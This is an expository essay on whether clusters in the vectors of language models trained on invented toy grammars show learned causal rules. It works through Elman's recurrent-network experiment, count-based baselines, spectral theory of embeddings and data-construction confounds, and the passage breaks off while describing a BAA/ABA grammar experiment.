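# Clustering on toy sequence grammars as evidence that a model has learned abstract causal rules

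## The claim, and what is needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. To study what such a network learns, researchers often train a small one on a language whose rules they wrote, then look at the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network holds for each symbol. These vectors often fall into groups that match the word classes in the rules, although nobody gave the network the classes. Researchers often conclude that the network has discovered the causal grammar behind its data just by learning to predict the next symbol.

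Milder forms of the claim are decades old. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) looked at a tree of such groups and wrote that "the network has discovered that there are several major categories of words". In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on an invented grammar with categories nested inside categories. They saved the network every 1,000 steps and plotted its vectors in two dimensions. The broadest categories had separated by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The researchers call each level "learned" once its groups appear in the plot. They also checked the predictions of a hundred more models on unseen strings. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of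 Neural Language Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes models as forming "categories that capture the true underlying data-generating process".

That last phrase is already close to a causal one, since a process is something that brings its results about. Others use the word outright. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, describe work by Nichani and colleagues, who looked at which earlier symbols a transformer draws on and argued that such networks can learn the true causal process behind their data. (A "causal language model", confusingly, is just one that reads from left to right. The name has nothing to do with causes in the data.)

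The conclusion combines several claims, and a good experiment can support some of them without bearing on the others. Separating them requires a few terms and an example small enough to check by hand.

### An eight-token grammar

A toy sequence grammar is a small set of invented rules, fully known to the experimenter, that generates the training sequences. A token is one symbol in a sequence, such as a word of the invented language. A latent category is a class of tokens that the experimenter uses in the rules but never labels in the training data, which contains only the tokens themselves.

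The running example has eight tokens in four latent categories: M = {m1, m2}, N = {n1, n2}, P = {p1, p2} and Q = {q1, q2}. Every sequence is an M token followed by an N token, or a P token followed by a Q token. That allows eight sequences, all equally likely:

m1 n1, m1 n2, m2 n1, m2 n2, p1 q1, p1 q2, p2 q1, p2 q2.

The claimed rule is "M causes N". A causal rule describes what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, as well as which values tend to occur together. Here it would mean that if someone replaced m1 with p1 before the second token existed, the second token would be a Q.

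In next-token prediction, the network gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that token. In the eight-token grammar, the first token is m1, m2, p1 or p2 with probability 1/4 each, so the average penalty for it is at least 2 bits. After that, two candidates remain with probability 1/2 each, which adds at least 1 bit. The lowest possible average is therefore 3 bits per sequence, even for a network that understands the causes.

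A network that has learned the rule "N follows M" and a network that has stored the eight sequences as a list both reach 3 bits. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a held-out combination, meaning a sequence of familiar tokens that the grammar allows but that was kept out of training. Holding out m2 n2 would work, though m2 would then have only one successor in training, which is weak evidence for any rule.

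Real experiments use larger categories. Wang and colleagues built nearly the same grammar with 250 tokens, randomly assigned to five categories of 50. M tokens always precede N tokens, P tokens always precede Q tokens, and the fifth category supplies filler. Half of their 10,000 five-token sequences contain one MN or PQ pair, and each of the 5,000 possible pairs appears exactly once. When they set aside a tenth of the sequences for testing, the training data contained none of the pairs in that tenth, but it contained every token in those pairs many times. The filler also lets a pair start at different places in the sequence. In the eight-token grammar, by contrast, M and P always come first and N and Q always come second, so position alone separates M and P from N and Q.

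### Vectors and clusters

An embedding is the fixed vector that a model stores for a token, so m1 has the same embedding wherever it occurs. A hidden state is the vector a model computes for a token in its context, so n1 can have different hidden states after m1 and after m2. The choice of which to group matters because context-dependent vectors can show patterns that embeddings cannot. In one invented language from *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), a tree structure over the string determines which token's category governs the next token. The model's vectors for whole strings still form clear blocks by the governing category.

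A cluster is a group of vectors that are closer to one another than to the rest, according to a stated distance measure and algorithm. Two algorithms are the most common in this literature. One is k-means, in which the experimenter picks a number k and places k centres among the vectors. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

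Suppose the embeddings are m1 = (0, 0), m2 = (0, 1), p1 = (4, 0) and p2 = (4, 1), and k is 2. If the centres start on m1 and p1, the algorithm finds the clusters {m1, m2} and {p1, p2}. If they start on m1 and m2, it first groups m1 with p1 and m2 with p2. The centres then move to (2, 0) and (2, 1), but every vector is still nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops with the wrong clusters. Researchers guard against this by running k-means from many starting points and keeping the tightest clusters. Repeated runs don't solve another problem, which is that k-means returns k clusters from any data, including noise.

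Hierarchical clustering doesn't require choosing k in advance. It starts with every vector on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest vectors or groups until one group is left. The record of these joins is a tree. With the numbers above, m1 joins m2 at distance 1, p1 joins p2 at distance 1, and the two pairs join at a distance of about 4. Tokens that join low in the tree are similar. The person reading the tree chooses where to cut it into "categories".

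Category recovery is the agreement between the clusters found in a model and the latent categories of the grammar. In the eight-token case, full recovery means four clusters, each containing the two tokens of one category.

### The inference in seven premises

Inferring a causal grammar from clusters requires all of the following premises. Each premise after the first comes with an explanation of why the earlier ones do not imply it.

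1. The vectors form clusters that match the latent categories.
2. Training produced the clusters. A network can give clustered vectors before it has learned anything, which is why the experimenter needs an untrained control: the same analysis run on the same network with random weights.
3. The clusters reflect more than the counts and layout of the data. Training may have put nothing into the vectors beyond a table of which tokens occur next to which, and in that table the rows for m1 and m2 are already identical.
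4. The model has a rule that extends to new cases. A network can store m1 and m2 side by side and still give m2 n2 almost no probability, because that pair never occurred in training.
5. The model uses the clusters in applying the rule. An outside analyst may be able to read the category off the vectors while the network computes its prediction from other information in them.
6. The rule is causal. A program that first tosses a coin between "M then N" and "P then Q", and only then fills both places, writes the same eight sequences equally often, although in that program M does not cause N.
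7. The result holds beyond this task. A correct account of one small network and eight unambiguous tokens leaves open what another network does with data whose categories overlap and shift with context.

Later premises can also hold where earlier ones fail. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026), a "student" network learned from parse trees that other networks had produced. It scored 0.989 for valid parses on held-out material, against 1.000 for the best of the original networks, yet its nineteen word vectors showed little grouping by category. This result comes from a single small grammar, but it shows that a lack of clusters is poor evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule.

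*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets similar conditions for saying that a network contains a "world model", an internal state from which a simple function can compute some feature of the world behind the data. It calls the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the same feature from the raw input, and "emergent" only if none can compute it from the output.

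Taken strictly, the eight-token grammar fails both conditions. If each token is given to the network as a one-hot vector, with one of eight inputs turned on, then a linear function can read any labelling of the tokens off the input, correct or not. And after m1 or m2, any accurate predictor gives n1 and n2 a combined probability of 1, so the output already distinguishes M from P. The task therefore very nearly forces a network to group m1 with m2. Li and colleagues recognise that it is difficult to compare simple functions across different spaces, and suggest a random network as a control.

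They also have a "causal" condition, a label that can mislead. It requires that the internal state drive some aspect of the network's output, which is premise 5. It has no bearing on whether M brings about N in the world that produced the sequences, which is premise 6. Mohammadpour and Franke call these "within-model" and "behind-data" causality, and their experiment shows how much the two can differ. They trained 45 tiny transformers on shuffled triplets of tokens, in which one hidden variable was the common cause of two others. The embeddings separated the cause from its effects, and the models extended their predictions, imperfectly, to combinations absent from their training data. When the researchers shifted the internal state that stood for the cause, the predictions changed roughly in line with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. These results strongly support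 premises 1, 4 and 5. Yet Mohammadpour and Franke write that the precise causal role of the common cause cannot be recovered in their set-up, and that the results do not transfer directly to large models.

### Why researchers use toy grammars

With ordinary text, nobody has the true categories to compare against. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Transparency at the Source* that if an analysis fails to find some rule of English in a model, the fault may lie with the model, the analysis, or the assumption that fluent English needs that rule. An invented grammar removes most of this doubt. If an analysis of the eight-token network puts m1 with p1, it has failed to recover the latent categories. The experimenter also knows the best attainable score, here 3 bits, and can see how far the network falls short of it.

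Jumelet and Zuidema add that artificial data is often trivially simple compared with real language. They therefore derived a grammar from a large corpus of books. The grammar has 54,497 distinct tokens and about 2.5 million rules, which makes it too large to call a toy, but it still gives exact probabilities.

An example from neuroscience shows why it helps to know a system's true structure when judging clusters found in it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers whose 3,510 transistors engineers understand completely. They report that a clustering method sorted the transistors into several "types" by their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type. The clusters had some meaning, since one of them grouped the clocked transistors, which hold the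 chip's state from moment to moment. But it would have been wrong to conclude that they were different kinds of component, and a researcher studying a brain would have had no blueprint to reveal the mistake.

However, a known grammar specifies the structure of the data, not of the network. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on three invented languages and applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into separate features. One feature was active only on adjectives, and they could confirm this label because they had the grammar. They then forced the feature to a range of fixed values while the model generated sentences. This hardly changed the proportions of adjectives or any other part of speech.

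To judge whether an account of the mechanism is right, the experimenter must also know the actual mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one way to ensure this by compiling a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that the network carries out exactly that program.

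## Elman's noun and verb clusters, and the same clusters by counting

The practice of inferring a network's categories from a tree of its hidden states goes back largely to Elman's 1990 experiment. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of the field, lists clustering words by hidden state among Elman's methods that remain relevant. The experiment drew a serious objection before it was published, and researchers soon found that word counts alone, without a network, give a similar tree.

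### The network and its tree

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which processes one word at a time. At each step, its 150 hidden units combine the current word with a copy of their previous values, so the hidden state retains some information about earlier words. The network uses that state to score each possible next word.

Elman generated the training text from 29 words. He sorted them into categories, such as human nouns, foods and verbs of destruction, and wrote sentence templates using those categories. One template is a human noun, an eating verb and a food, as in "woman eat sandwich". (He reports thirteen categories and fifteen templates, but the printed tables list twelve and sixteen.) The generator made 10,000 random sentences of two or three words and joined them, without breaks, into a stream of 27,354 words. Each word entered the network as a one-hot vector of 31 numbers,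 two of them unused. Such vectors are all equally far apart, so the inputs contained no information about which words belonged together. The network went through the stream six times.

The generator chose each next word at random, so no network could predict it exactly. After training, the error measured against the actual next word was 0.88, while a network with all its outputs off would have scored 1.0. For a fairer target, Elman gathered, at each word, all the sentences that were identical up to that point and computed how often each possible word came next. The root-mean-square (RMS) error against these frequencies was 0.053. The mean cosine between output and target was 0.916, where 1 would mean they were exactly proportional.

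These scores are good, but they come from the training sentences. Zhang's *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method* reprints the grammar with its full word lists, which allow only about 650 different sentences (excluding a stray "break" among the nouns). Ten thousand random sentences will include most of those, many of them several times, so a stored list of sentences could score as well here as it does in the eight-token grammar.

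Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and saved the hidden state at every word. He averaged each word's states over all its occurrences and applied hierarchical clustering to the resulting 29 vectors. The top of the tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large ones (dragon, monster, lion) and small ones (cat, mouse, dog). The inanimates had one branch for breakable things, one for foods, and one for book, rock and car.

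Elman had written the templates using nearly the same categories as these clusters. In Zhang's lists, "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" always appear together, so the generator treats them as interchangeable. The same is true within each of the six groups of nouns at the bottom of the tree. The network did have to work out the grouping from word order, but the experiment tests whether a network can recover divisions that an experimenter has built into the text. It gives no evidence that the network would find divisions of its own.

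Elman also acknowledged that "the content of the categories is not known to the network." Nothing in the training connects "glass" with things that break. If he had replaced all 29 words with nonsense syllables, the inputs would have been the same one-hot vectors and the tree would have had the same shape. A reader of the tree supplies the label "breakable." The researcher Jay McClelland compared the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

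### Plate's objection

In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging each word's hidden states could itself create the clusters. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words. Nouns of one category follow the same kinds of words, so the averages for "glass" and "plate" are taken over nearly the same contexts and will be close together even if the network has learned nothing. Plate's remedy was to cluster the hidden states from individual occurrences and check that each is closer to those of the same word than to those of any other word.

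Elman did this for the whole stream. He reported that the tree would look the same, except that each word's branch would divide into its separate occurrences. No occurrence landed on another word's branch. With a few exceptions, "boy" at the start of a sentence grouped apart from "boy" at the end, and "girl" divided the same way.

This check answers the objection that the tree came from averaging before clustering. It doesn't settle whether learning produced the tree, because a device that learns nothing can pass the same check. Suppose the device's state is sixteen numbers, a one-hot vector for the current token of the eight-token grammar and a half-strength one-hot vector for the previous token. If it reads the eight sequences one after another in random order, two occurrences of the same token are at most 0.71 apart, while occurrences of different tokens are at least 1.41 apart. Every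 occurrence therefore falls on its own token's branch.

The categories appear one level up. A common rule joins branches by the average distance between their members, which puts n1 and n2 1.50 apart, because both follow m1 or m2 and their traces coincide half the time. The distance from n1 to q1, which follows only p1 or p2, is 1.58. So n1 joins n2 and q1 joins q2, although the device has no weights to train. The clustering algorithm still does the averaging that worried Plate. To find out what training contributed, Elman would have had to run both analyses on the same network before training, and he reports no such control.

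### The eight-token grammar by hand

The device hints at a simpler way to get the clusters, which is to count. The distributional profile of a token is the list of frequencies with which other tokens occur before, after or near it. Suppose the eight sequences run together in random order, as in Elman's stream. After m1 comes n1 or n2, half the time each. After n1 a new sequence starts, so the next token is m1, m2, p1 or p2, a quarter of the time each. The full profiles are:

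| Token | Next token | Preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| m1, m2 | n1, n2 (1/2 each) | n1, n2, q1, q2 (1/4 each) |
| p1, p2 | q1, q2 (1/2 each) | n1, n2, q1, q2 (1/4 each) |
| n1, n2 | m1, m2, p1, p2 (1/4 each) | m1, m2 (1/2 each) |
| q1, q2 | m1, m2, p1, p2 (1/4 each) | p1, p2 (1/2 each) |

Tokens with identical profiles are at distance zero, so they cluster together. The next-token profiles give three groups: {m1, m2}, {p1, p2} and {n1, n2, q1, q2}. N and Q merge because each is followed by a fresh start. The preceding-token profiles also give three groups: {n1, n2}, {q1, q2} and {m1, m2, p1, p2}. Concatenating the two profiles recovers all four latent categories without a model.

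The counts also produce a hierarchy. With both profiles, m1 is at distance 1 from p1, and n1 from q1, while every token that opens a sequence is at distance 1.22 from every token that closes one. The tree therefore joins M with P and N with Q before it joins openers with closers, and someone who didn't know the grammar might well label its two main branches "nouns" and "verbs". It never joins M with N alone, although the claimed rule connects those categories, because clustering groups tokens that can replace each other and the rule links tokens that follow each other.

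### Chater and Conkey's comparison

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made this comparison on Elman's grammar. They first trained a network of the same kind as Elman's, also with 150 hidden units, but it predicted less well, with an RMS error of 0.2 against his 0.05. They suggest that their one-hot inputs may be the reason, but Elman's were one-hot too, so the gap has no good explanation. Their tree of averaged states was also weaker, separating nouns from verbs poorly and confusing some of the smaller classes.

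Chater and Conkey then tried other ways of averaging the hidden states. Elman had averaged all the states that arose when the network read a word such as "boy". Chater and Conkey instead averaged the states from which the network had to predict "boy". This gave much better clusters, which separated nouns from verbs and clearly distinguished the kinds of noun, but distinguished the kinds of verb less clearly. Averaging the changes in the hidden state that each word caused worked about as well.

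Each way of pooling has a counterpart in the counts. States pooled by the word just read correspond to next-word profiles, and states pooled by the word about to be read correspond to preceding-word profiles. Changes of state correspond to changes in the probabilities of what comes next. When Chater and Conkey clustered the next-word probabilities directly, the resulting tree closely resembled the weak tree from their network. They report that the other two kinds of count also gave results similar to those of their network counterparts.

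The eight-token grammar, where N and Q merge because both end a sequence, suggests why next-word profiles did worst. In Elman's text, a verb such as "sleep" always ends its sentence and a noun such as "sandwich" usually does. The next word after either is typically the noun that opens a new sentence, so some nouns and verbs have similar next-word profiles.

Chater and Conkey concluded that the structure of the data, not the type of network, limited the clusters. In the same paper, they found that a more computationally intensive training method, which carries error signals back through several time steps, learned simple sequence tasks better than Elman's. They did not test that method on this grammar, but they expected it to give much the same clusters. They allowed that it might learn more from a complex grammar.

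Count-based clustering already worked on real text. Zhang describes a 1992 system by Steven Finch and Nick Chater that gave each word a list of 600 numbers, recording how often each of 150 frequent words appeared in each of the two positions before it and the two after it. The system then grouped words with similar lists.

### Why counts shape the vectors

Chater and Conkey found the resemblance by experiment, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) derive it from theory in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They start from the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for that token with a vector for the context so far. They write the training data as a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. A cell contains 1 if the token ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average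 from every cell in that column.

Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of one number for every token, one for every context, and an overall strength called the singular value. In idealised training, the model's token and context vectors line up with these patterns, and the strongest patterns contribute most. The model learns the patterns by reducing its prediction error, without ever building the table.

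For the eight-token grammar, this takes a few lines if the context is the last token alone. The table has only two patterns. The stronger, with singular value √10 (about 3.2), separates openers from closers. The weaker, with singular value 2, separates the n tokens from the q tokens and, on the context side, contexts ending in M from contexts ending in P. Neither pattern separates the token vectors of m1 and p1, because both tokens can follow the same contexts. The token vectors therefore form the groups {n}, {q} and {m, p}, while the context vectors form {m}, {p} and {n, q}. These are the same two groupings found by hand count.

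*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves that contexts allowing the same set of next tokens merge, converging to a single direction even if the probabilities of those tokens differ. The model can still get the probabilities right because it keeps them in a separate component, which becomes small relative to the rest. Clustering the final hidden states of an ideally trained network on the eight-token grammar should therefore produce three groups, and this would not be evidence that the network had failed to learn the fourth category.

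The theory also predicts the order of learning. If the network trains on squared error from small starting weights, each pattern appears at a time inversely proportional to its singular value. In the eight-token grammar, the finer division should take about 1.6 times as long to appear as the broad one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It distinguished animals from plants by the twentieth pass through the data, and learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between the fortieth and the two-hundredth. This account also predicts the broad-to-narrow sequence that Wang and colleagues saw in their nested grammar, without assuming that the network grasps a general concept before its special cases.

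Patterns match concepts less closely on real text. Using stories and encyclopedia articles limited to a thousand-word vocabulary, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that most single patterns had no clear meaning. Combining the signs of the five to seven strongest patterns gave recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs and proper names. K-means with 32 or 64 clusters also gave some readable groups. The mathematics assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, very long training and a network that can place each context anywhere. Real language models use vectors shorter than the vocabulary, and how the account applies to transformers is an open question.

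### Symmetry in the counts

A related line of work concerns word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector by training on which words occur near which. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result by Karkada that makes these vectors computable from counts. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of each word on its own. The relevant table is

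M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if they occur together more often, and −2 if they never do. An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The vectors word2vec learns are approximately the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

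In the eight-token grammar, if only immediate neighbours are counted, in either order, m1 and n1 are neighbours three times as often as chance predicts, which gives an entry of 1. The entry for m1 and q1 is 0, and the entry for m1 and m2, which are never neighbours, is −2. The matrix of these entries has only one eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, and it gives one sign to M and N and the other to P and Q. On this theory, a word2vec-style model would put m1, m2, n1 and n2 at one point and the other four tokens at another. Its clusters would match the two types of sequence, not the latent categories. The same text can therefore yield different clusters depending on which counts a training method responds to.

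Karkada and colleagues use the table to explain why language models place the months on a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so each month's row is roughly the previous month's row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any table with that symmetry are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest pair of waves traces a circle. The predicted shape matches the one found in word2vec-style vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models.

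They then removed all the counts of months occurring with other months. The circle survived, with the months in the right order, in vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words (they left out "May", which has other meanings). It survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" tends to occur with December and "beach" with August, so the time of year affects a large part of the table, and deleting 144 entries barely changes its main patterns. The researchers could rebuild the circle from the months and a few strongly seasonal words, but not from the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

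In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur together stays roughly the same if both are transposed or inverted. They used that symmetry to predict that the chord vectors form a circle of fifths in their main plane, and the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same structure, with a cosine of 0.91.

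Trees like Elman's can also come from symmetry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, take word hierarchies from WordNet, a dictionary database that records, for instance, that a bird is an animal, and find that words closer together in the hierarchy occur together more often. For example, four words can form two pairs, bird and fish, and flower and tree. If a is the table entry of a word with itself, b its entry with the other word in its pair, and c its entry with either word of the other pair, then the division between animals and plants has eigenvalue a + b − 2c, and the division between bird and fish has eigenvalue a − b. The broad division has the larger eigenvalue whenever b is greater than c, which means that words in the same pair occur together more often than words from different pairs.

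Nava and Wyart prove a general version for whole trees, confirm it in word2vec vectors, and find the same pattern in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. Other researchers had argued that such hierarchies arise because they are useful, letting a model change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Nava and Wyart reply that pairwise counts are enough to produce the geometry, so it need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

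The relevant symmetry for word categories is a simple swap of two tokens. Swapping m1 and m2 throughout the training text of the eight-token grammar leaves every expected count the same, so any method that works from the counts must treat the two alike.

These results are narrower than the range of examples suggests. The proofs concern word2vec-style vectors, and the match with large language models has been observed but not proved. Karkada and colleagues point out that language models also adjust their vectors to context, so that "May" moves towards its place on the circle as the surrounding words make clear that it is a month. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their counts have a clear symmetry, and expect many families of words to have none.

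### Whether extracting statistics counts as learning

A defender of Elman's conclusion can accept all of this and reply that the network had to extract the statistics by itself. An analyst who makes a table has already decided which neighbours to count, while the network learned states that reflect the right frequencies from one-hot vectors and an error signal. Chater and Conkey themselves describe their network as successfully sampling the relevant statistic.

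The reply is right that this is learning, and *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) reports an experiment that tracked it during training. A network of Elman's type was trained on the 43 strings of three to eight letters that a small grammar allows. Every 50 passes, its predictions were compared with the true probabilities of the next letter given the preceding zero to six letters. Before training, letter frequencies matched the predictions best. At 50 and 100 passes, probabilities given one preceding letter matched best. Progressively longer contexts then matched best, up to five letters, and the match with six-letter contexts was still improving late in training.

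So the network learned much more than a table of neighbouring pairs. Its predictions after the same letter came to depend on letters several steps earlier. But a table of longer contexts would do the same, and for 43 short strings, a table of six-letter contexts is close to a list of the strings.

The months experiment supports the reply better. The circle survived without any direct counts between months because compressing the whole table into fewer dimensions revealed a variable, the time of year, that no single entry contains. A method that does this has recovered something about how the text was produced, even if it used only counts. Whether to call the result a concept is partly a matter of definition. If a category is just a class of words that occur in the same places, a network whose states group those words has acquired the category, and we can explain how from the counts.

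The reply doesn't make the tree evidence for anything further. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. A network that applies rules to categories would give Elman's tree, but so would one that has only learned which words follow which. Since clustering the counts directly also gives much the same tree, we can't use the tree to tell these networks apart. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the clusters reflect more than the counts, though it isn't evidence against rules either.

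If a network's clusters matched the latent categories more closely than clusters from any table of counts covering the same stretch of text, the network would have added something beyond the counts. This is easy to check for a toy grammar, but the table has to cover the same context as the hidden states. Suppose an experimenter clusters hidden states from the middle of a network, which can carry information about both the current token and the one before, and finds all four categories of the eight-token grammar. Next-token counts alone give three, so the network would seem to have discovered the fourth, even though the preceding-token counts in the same table also reveal it. Even if the network did better than the counts in a fair comparison, that would show only how it arranges familiar tokens, not what it does with an unfamiliar one, such as "zog", the invented word that Elman later substituted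 for "man".

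## How the construction of the data can produce the clusters

Counts can group tokens by category only if the categories differ statistically in the text, and a hand-written grammar usually makes them differ in several ways besides the rule under study. An experimenter studying the rule "M then N" also has to decide where M tokens appear in a sequence, how often each one occurs and how long the sequences are. If any of these differs between categories, a network can separate the categories without learning which token follows which.

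The most general check is to delete the rule, keep everything else and train again. In the eight-token grammar, this means letting either N or Q follow either M or P, which allows sixteen sequences instead of eight. m1 and p1 then have identical distributional profiles, as do n1 and q1. But when next-token and preceding-token profiles are combined, every opener is still at distance 1 from every closer, down from 1.22, and the counts still give two clusters, {m1, m2, p1, p2} and {n1, n2, q1, q2}. So in the original grammar the rule accounts for the separation of M from P and of N from Q, while position is enough to separate openers from closers.

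### Position, frequency and length

Position alone can reveal any number of categories. Suppose a designer assigns a different category to each of five places in a sequence. A network can recover all five categories by learning which tokens belong in which place, even if every token is chosen independently of the others. People also use position. In *Statistical Speech Segmentation and Word Learning in Parallel*, adults listened to invented languages modelled on speech to children. When object names had a regular place in the phrase and a clear onset, the listeners picked them out and matched them to objects, but they did no better than chance on the other words.

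Researchers can control for position by putting filler around the rule-governed tokens and varying where they start, as Wang and colleagues did in their grammar of M, N, P and Q tokens. This removes most of the positional cue. But in a five-token sequence, the M of an MN pair can only be in positions one to four and the N in positions two to five, so M never comes last and N never comes first. Position can therefore still separate M from N in that grammar, though not M from P. Cutting the training sequences out of one long stream at random points would remove this remaining cue.

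Token frequency can reveal categories even when no token carries information about the next. *Clustering in Block Markov Chains* (Sanders, Proutière and Yun, 2017) gives an example with two equal-sized categories in which the next-token probabilities are the same after every token. If the next token comes from the second category 70% of the time, tokens in that category appear more than twice as often as the others, so an observer with enough text can sort the tokens by counting them.

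Large language models also arrange words by frequency. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the embeddings of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through 339 saved stages of training. The embeddings came to match word meaning and parts of speech mostly early in training, but words of similar frequency rank kept drawing closer together throughout. Function words such as "the" are also among the most frequent words, and Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also found that only the hundred most common words completely lost their initial random arrangement, so a toy category made of rare tokens might form no cluster even if the network handles it correctly.

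A designer can control for token frequency by giving every token the same frequency. With existing text, shuffling provides a similar control. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) shuffled the tokens in a 500-million-token slice of Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but removed its contexts. He then retrained two older kinds of word vector, GloVe and skip-gram (a version of word2vec), on the shuffled text. A clustering algorithm that leaves isolated points unassigned found five clusters in the skip-gram vectors from the intact text and three in the GloVe vectors, but none in the shuffled-text vectors he examined.

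In this case, the clusters depended on context, but another sign of structure, the overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby words, largely did not. Quigley compared this overlap with that in a random cloud of points of the same overall shape. Skip-gram vectors from the shuffled text had 91% of the excess overlap found in vectors from the original text, so this measure alone gives no grounds for crediting the structure to context.

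Sequence length can reveal a token's category even when the next token does not. Suppose N and Q merge into one category X, and the sequences take the form "m x" or "p x u", where u is a filler token. The same tokens now come right after M and P, but a network that has to predict where a sequence ends must encode whether it began with M or P. Its vectors for the two will therefore differ, and an analyst might mistake this difference for evidence that the network has learned a rule about what each can combine with. Making all sequences equally long removes the cue, as does drawing each length at random, regardless of category.

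### Markers, interchangeable tokens and templates

A toy grammar can put the token a before every M token and b before every P token, much as an article comes before a noun in many languages. M and P will then form separate clusters even if the designer deletes the rule and lets N or Q follow either. To test whether the model has learned the rule, the designer should leave out the markers or choose between a and b at random for each sequence.

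*When Meaning Is Not Enough*, an article on how children sort words into categories, cites artificial-language experiments in which children learned grammatical structure better when several cues marked the words consistently, and infants failed when the cues were unreliable. A network that groups tokens by their markers is therefore still learning, and may be doing something children also do, but the grouping gives no evidence about whether it has learned the rule "M then N".

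Most toy grammars also make the members of a category exactly interchangeable, like m1 and m2 in the eight-token grammar, which makes the clusters as tight as possible. Buchholz makes this assumption in his theory of token classes in *Learning Partitions from Context*, but points out that real categories are far from satisfying it. Mammals generally don't lay eggs, but the platypus does, and one could also sort the same species by habitat, colour or size.

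A fairer test gives each token its own next-token probabilities. Suppose m1 is followed by n1 90% of the time and by n2 10% of the time, m2 does the reverse, and the P and Q tokens follow the same pattern. The next-token profile of m1 is now 1.13 from that of m2 and 1.28 from that of p1, up from 0 and 1, so the categories are still there, but only barely. If m1 is always followed by n1 and m2 by n2, the two distances are equal and the category M disappears from these counts.

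The last problem is that test sequences often come from the same templates as the training sequences and share their accidental regularities. A network that has learned only "m or p first, n or q second" would give the held-out m2 n2 a reasonable probability, and the experimenter might conclude that it has learned the rule. But the network would also give a reasonable probability to m2 q2, which fits the template but breaks the rule. A good test set therefore includes such violations, along with grammatical sequences built on a template that the network hasn't seen.

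Researchers who teach artificial grammars to people and animals have faced this problem for decades. One influential experiment reported that people, but not cotton-top tamarin monkeys, could tell apart strings from two kinds of grammar after training on the more complex kind. Later work found that the people could have relied on simpler cues. *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments* (Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review of cross-species studies that identified three such cues: test sequences had occurred wholly or partly in training, began the same way as training sequences, or correlated with them in other ways. Trotter and colleagues argue that a study with any of these features can't conclusively show that the learner acquired the rule.

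Templates shape clusters in ordinary text too. In word vectors trained on news articles, Quigley found dense clusters of first names, surnames, sports players and the cities that appear in datelines, all of which occur in standard formats. Quigley found no such clusters for colours, animals or parts of the body.

### The BAA and ABA experiment

*Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar that avoids most of these problems. It has four categories of 20 tokens each, A, B, M and N, plus 100 filler tokens, U. (M and N are unrelated to the categories of the eight-token grammar.) Every string is seven tokens long. A "core" string contains a three-token pattern, either BAA or ABA, at a random position, and one context token somewhere outside the pattern. The context token is an M if the pattern is BAA and an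 N if it is ABA, as in "M U B A A U U" and "U A B A U U N".

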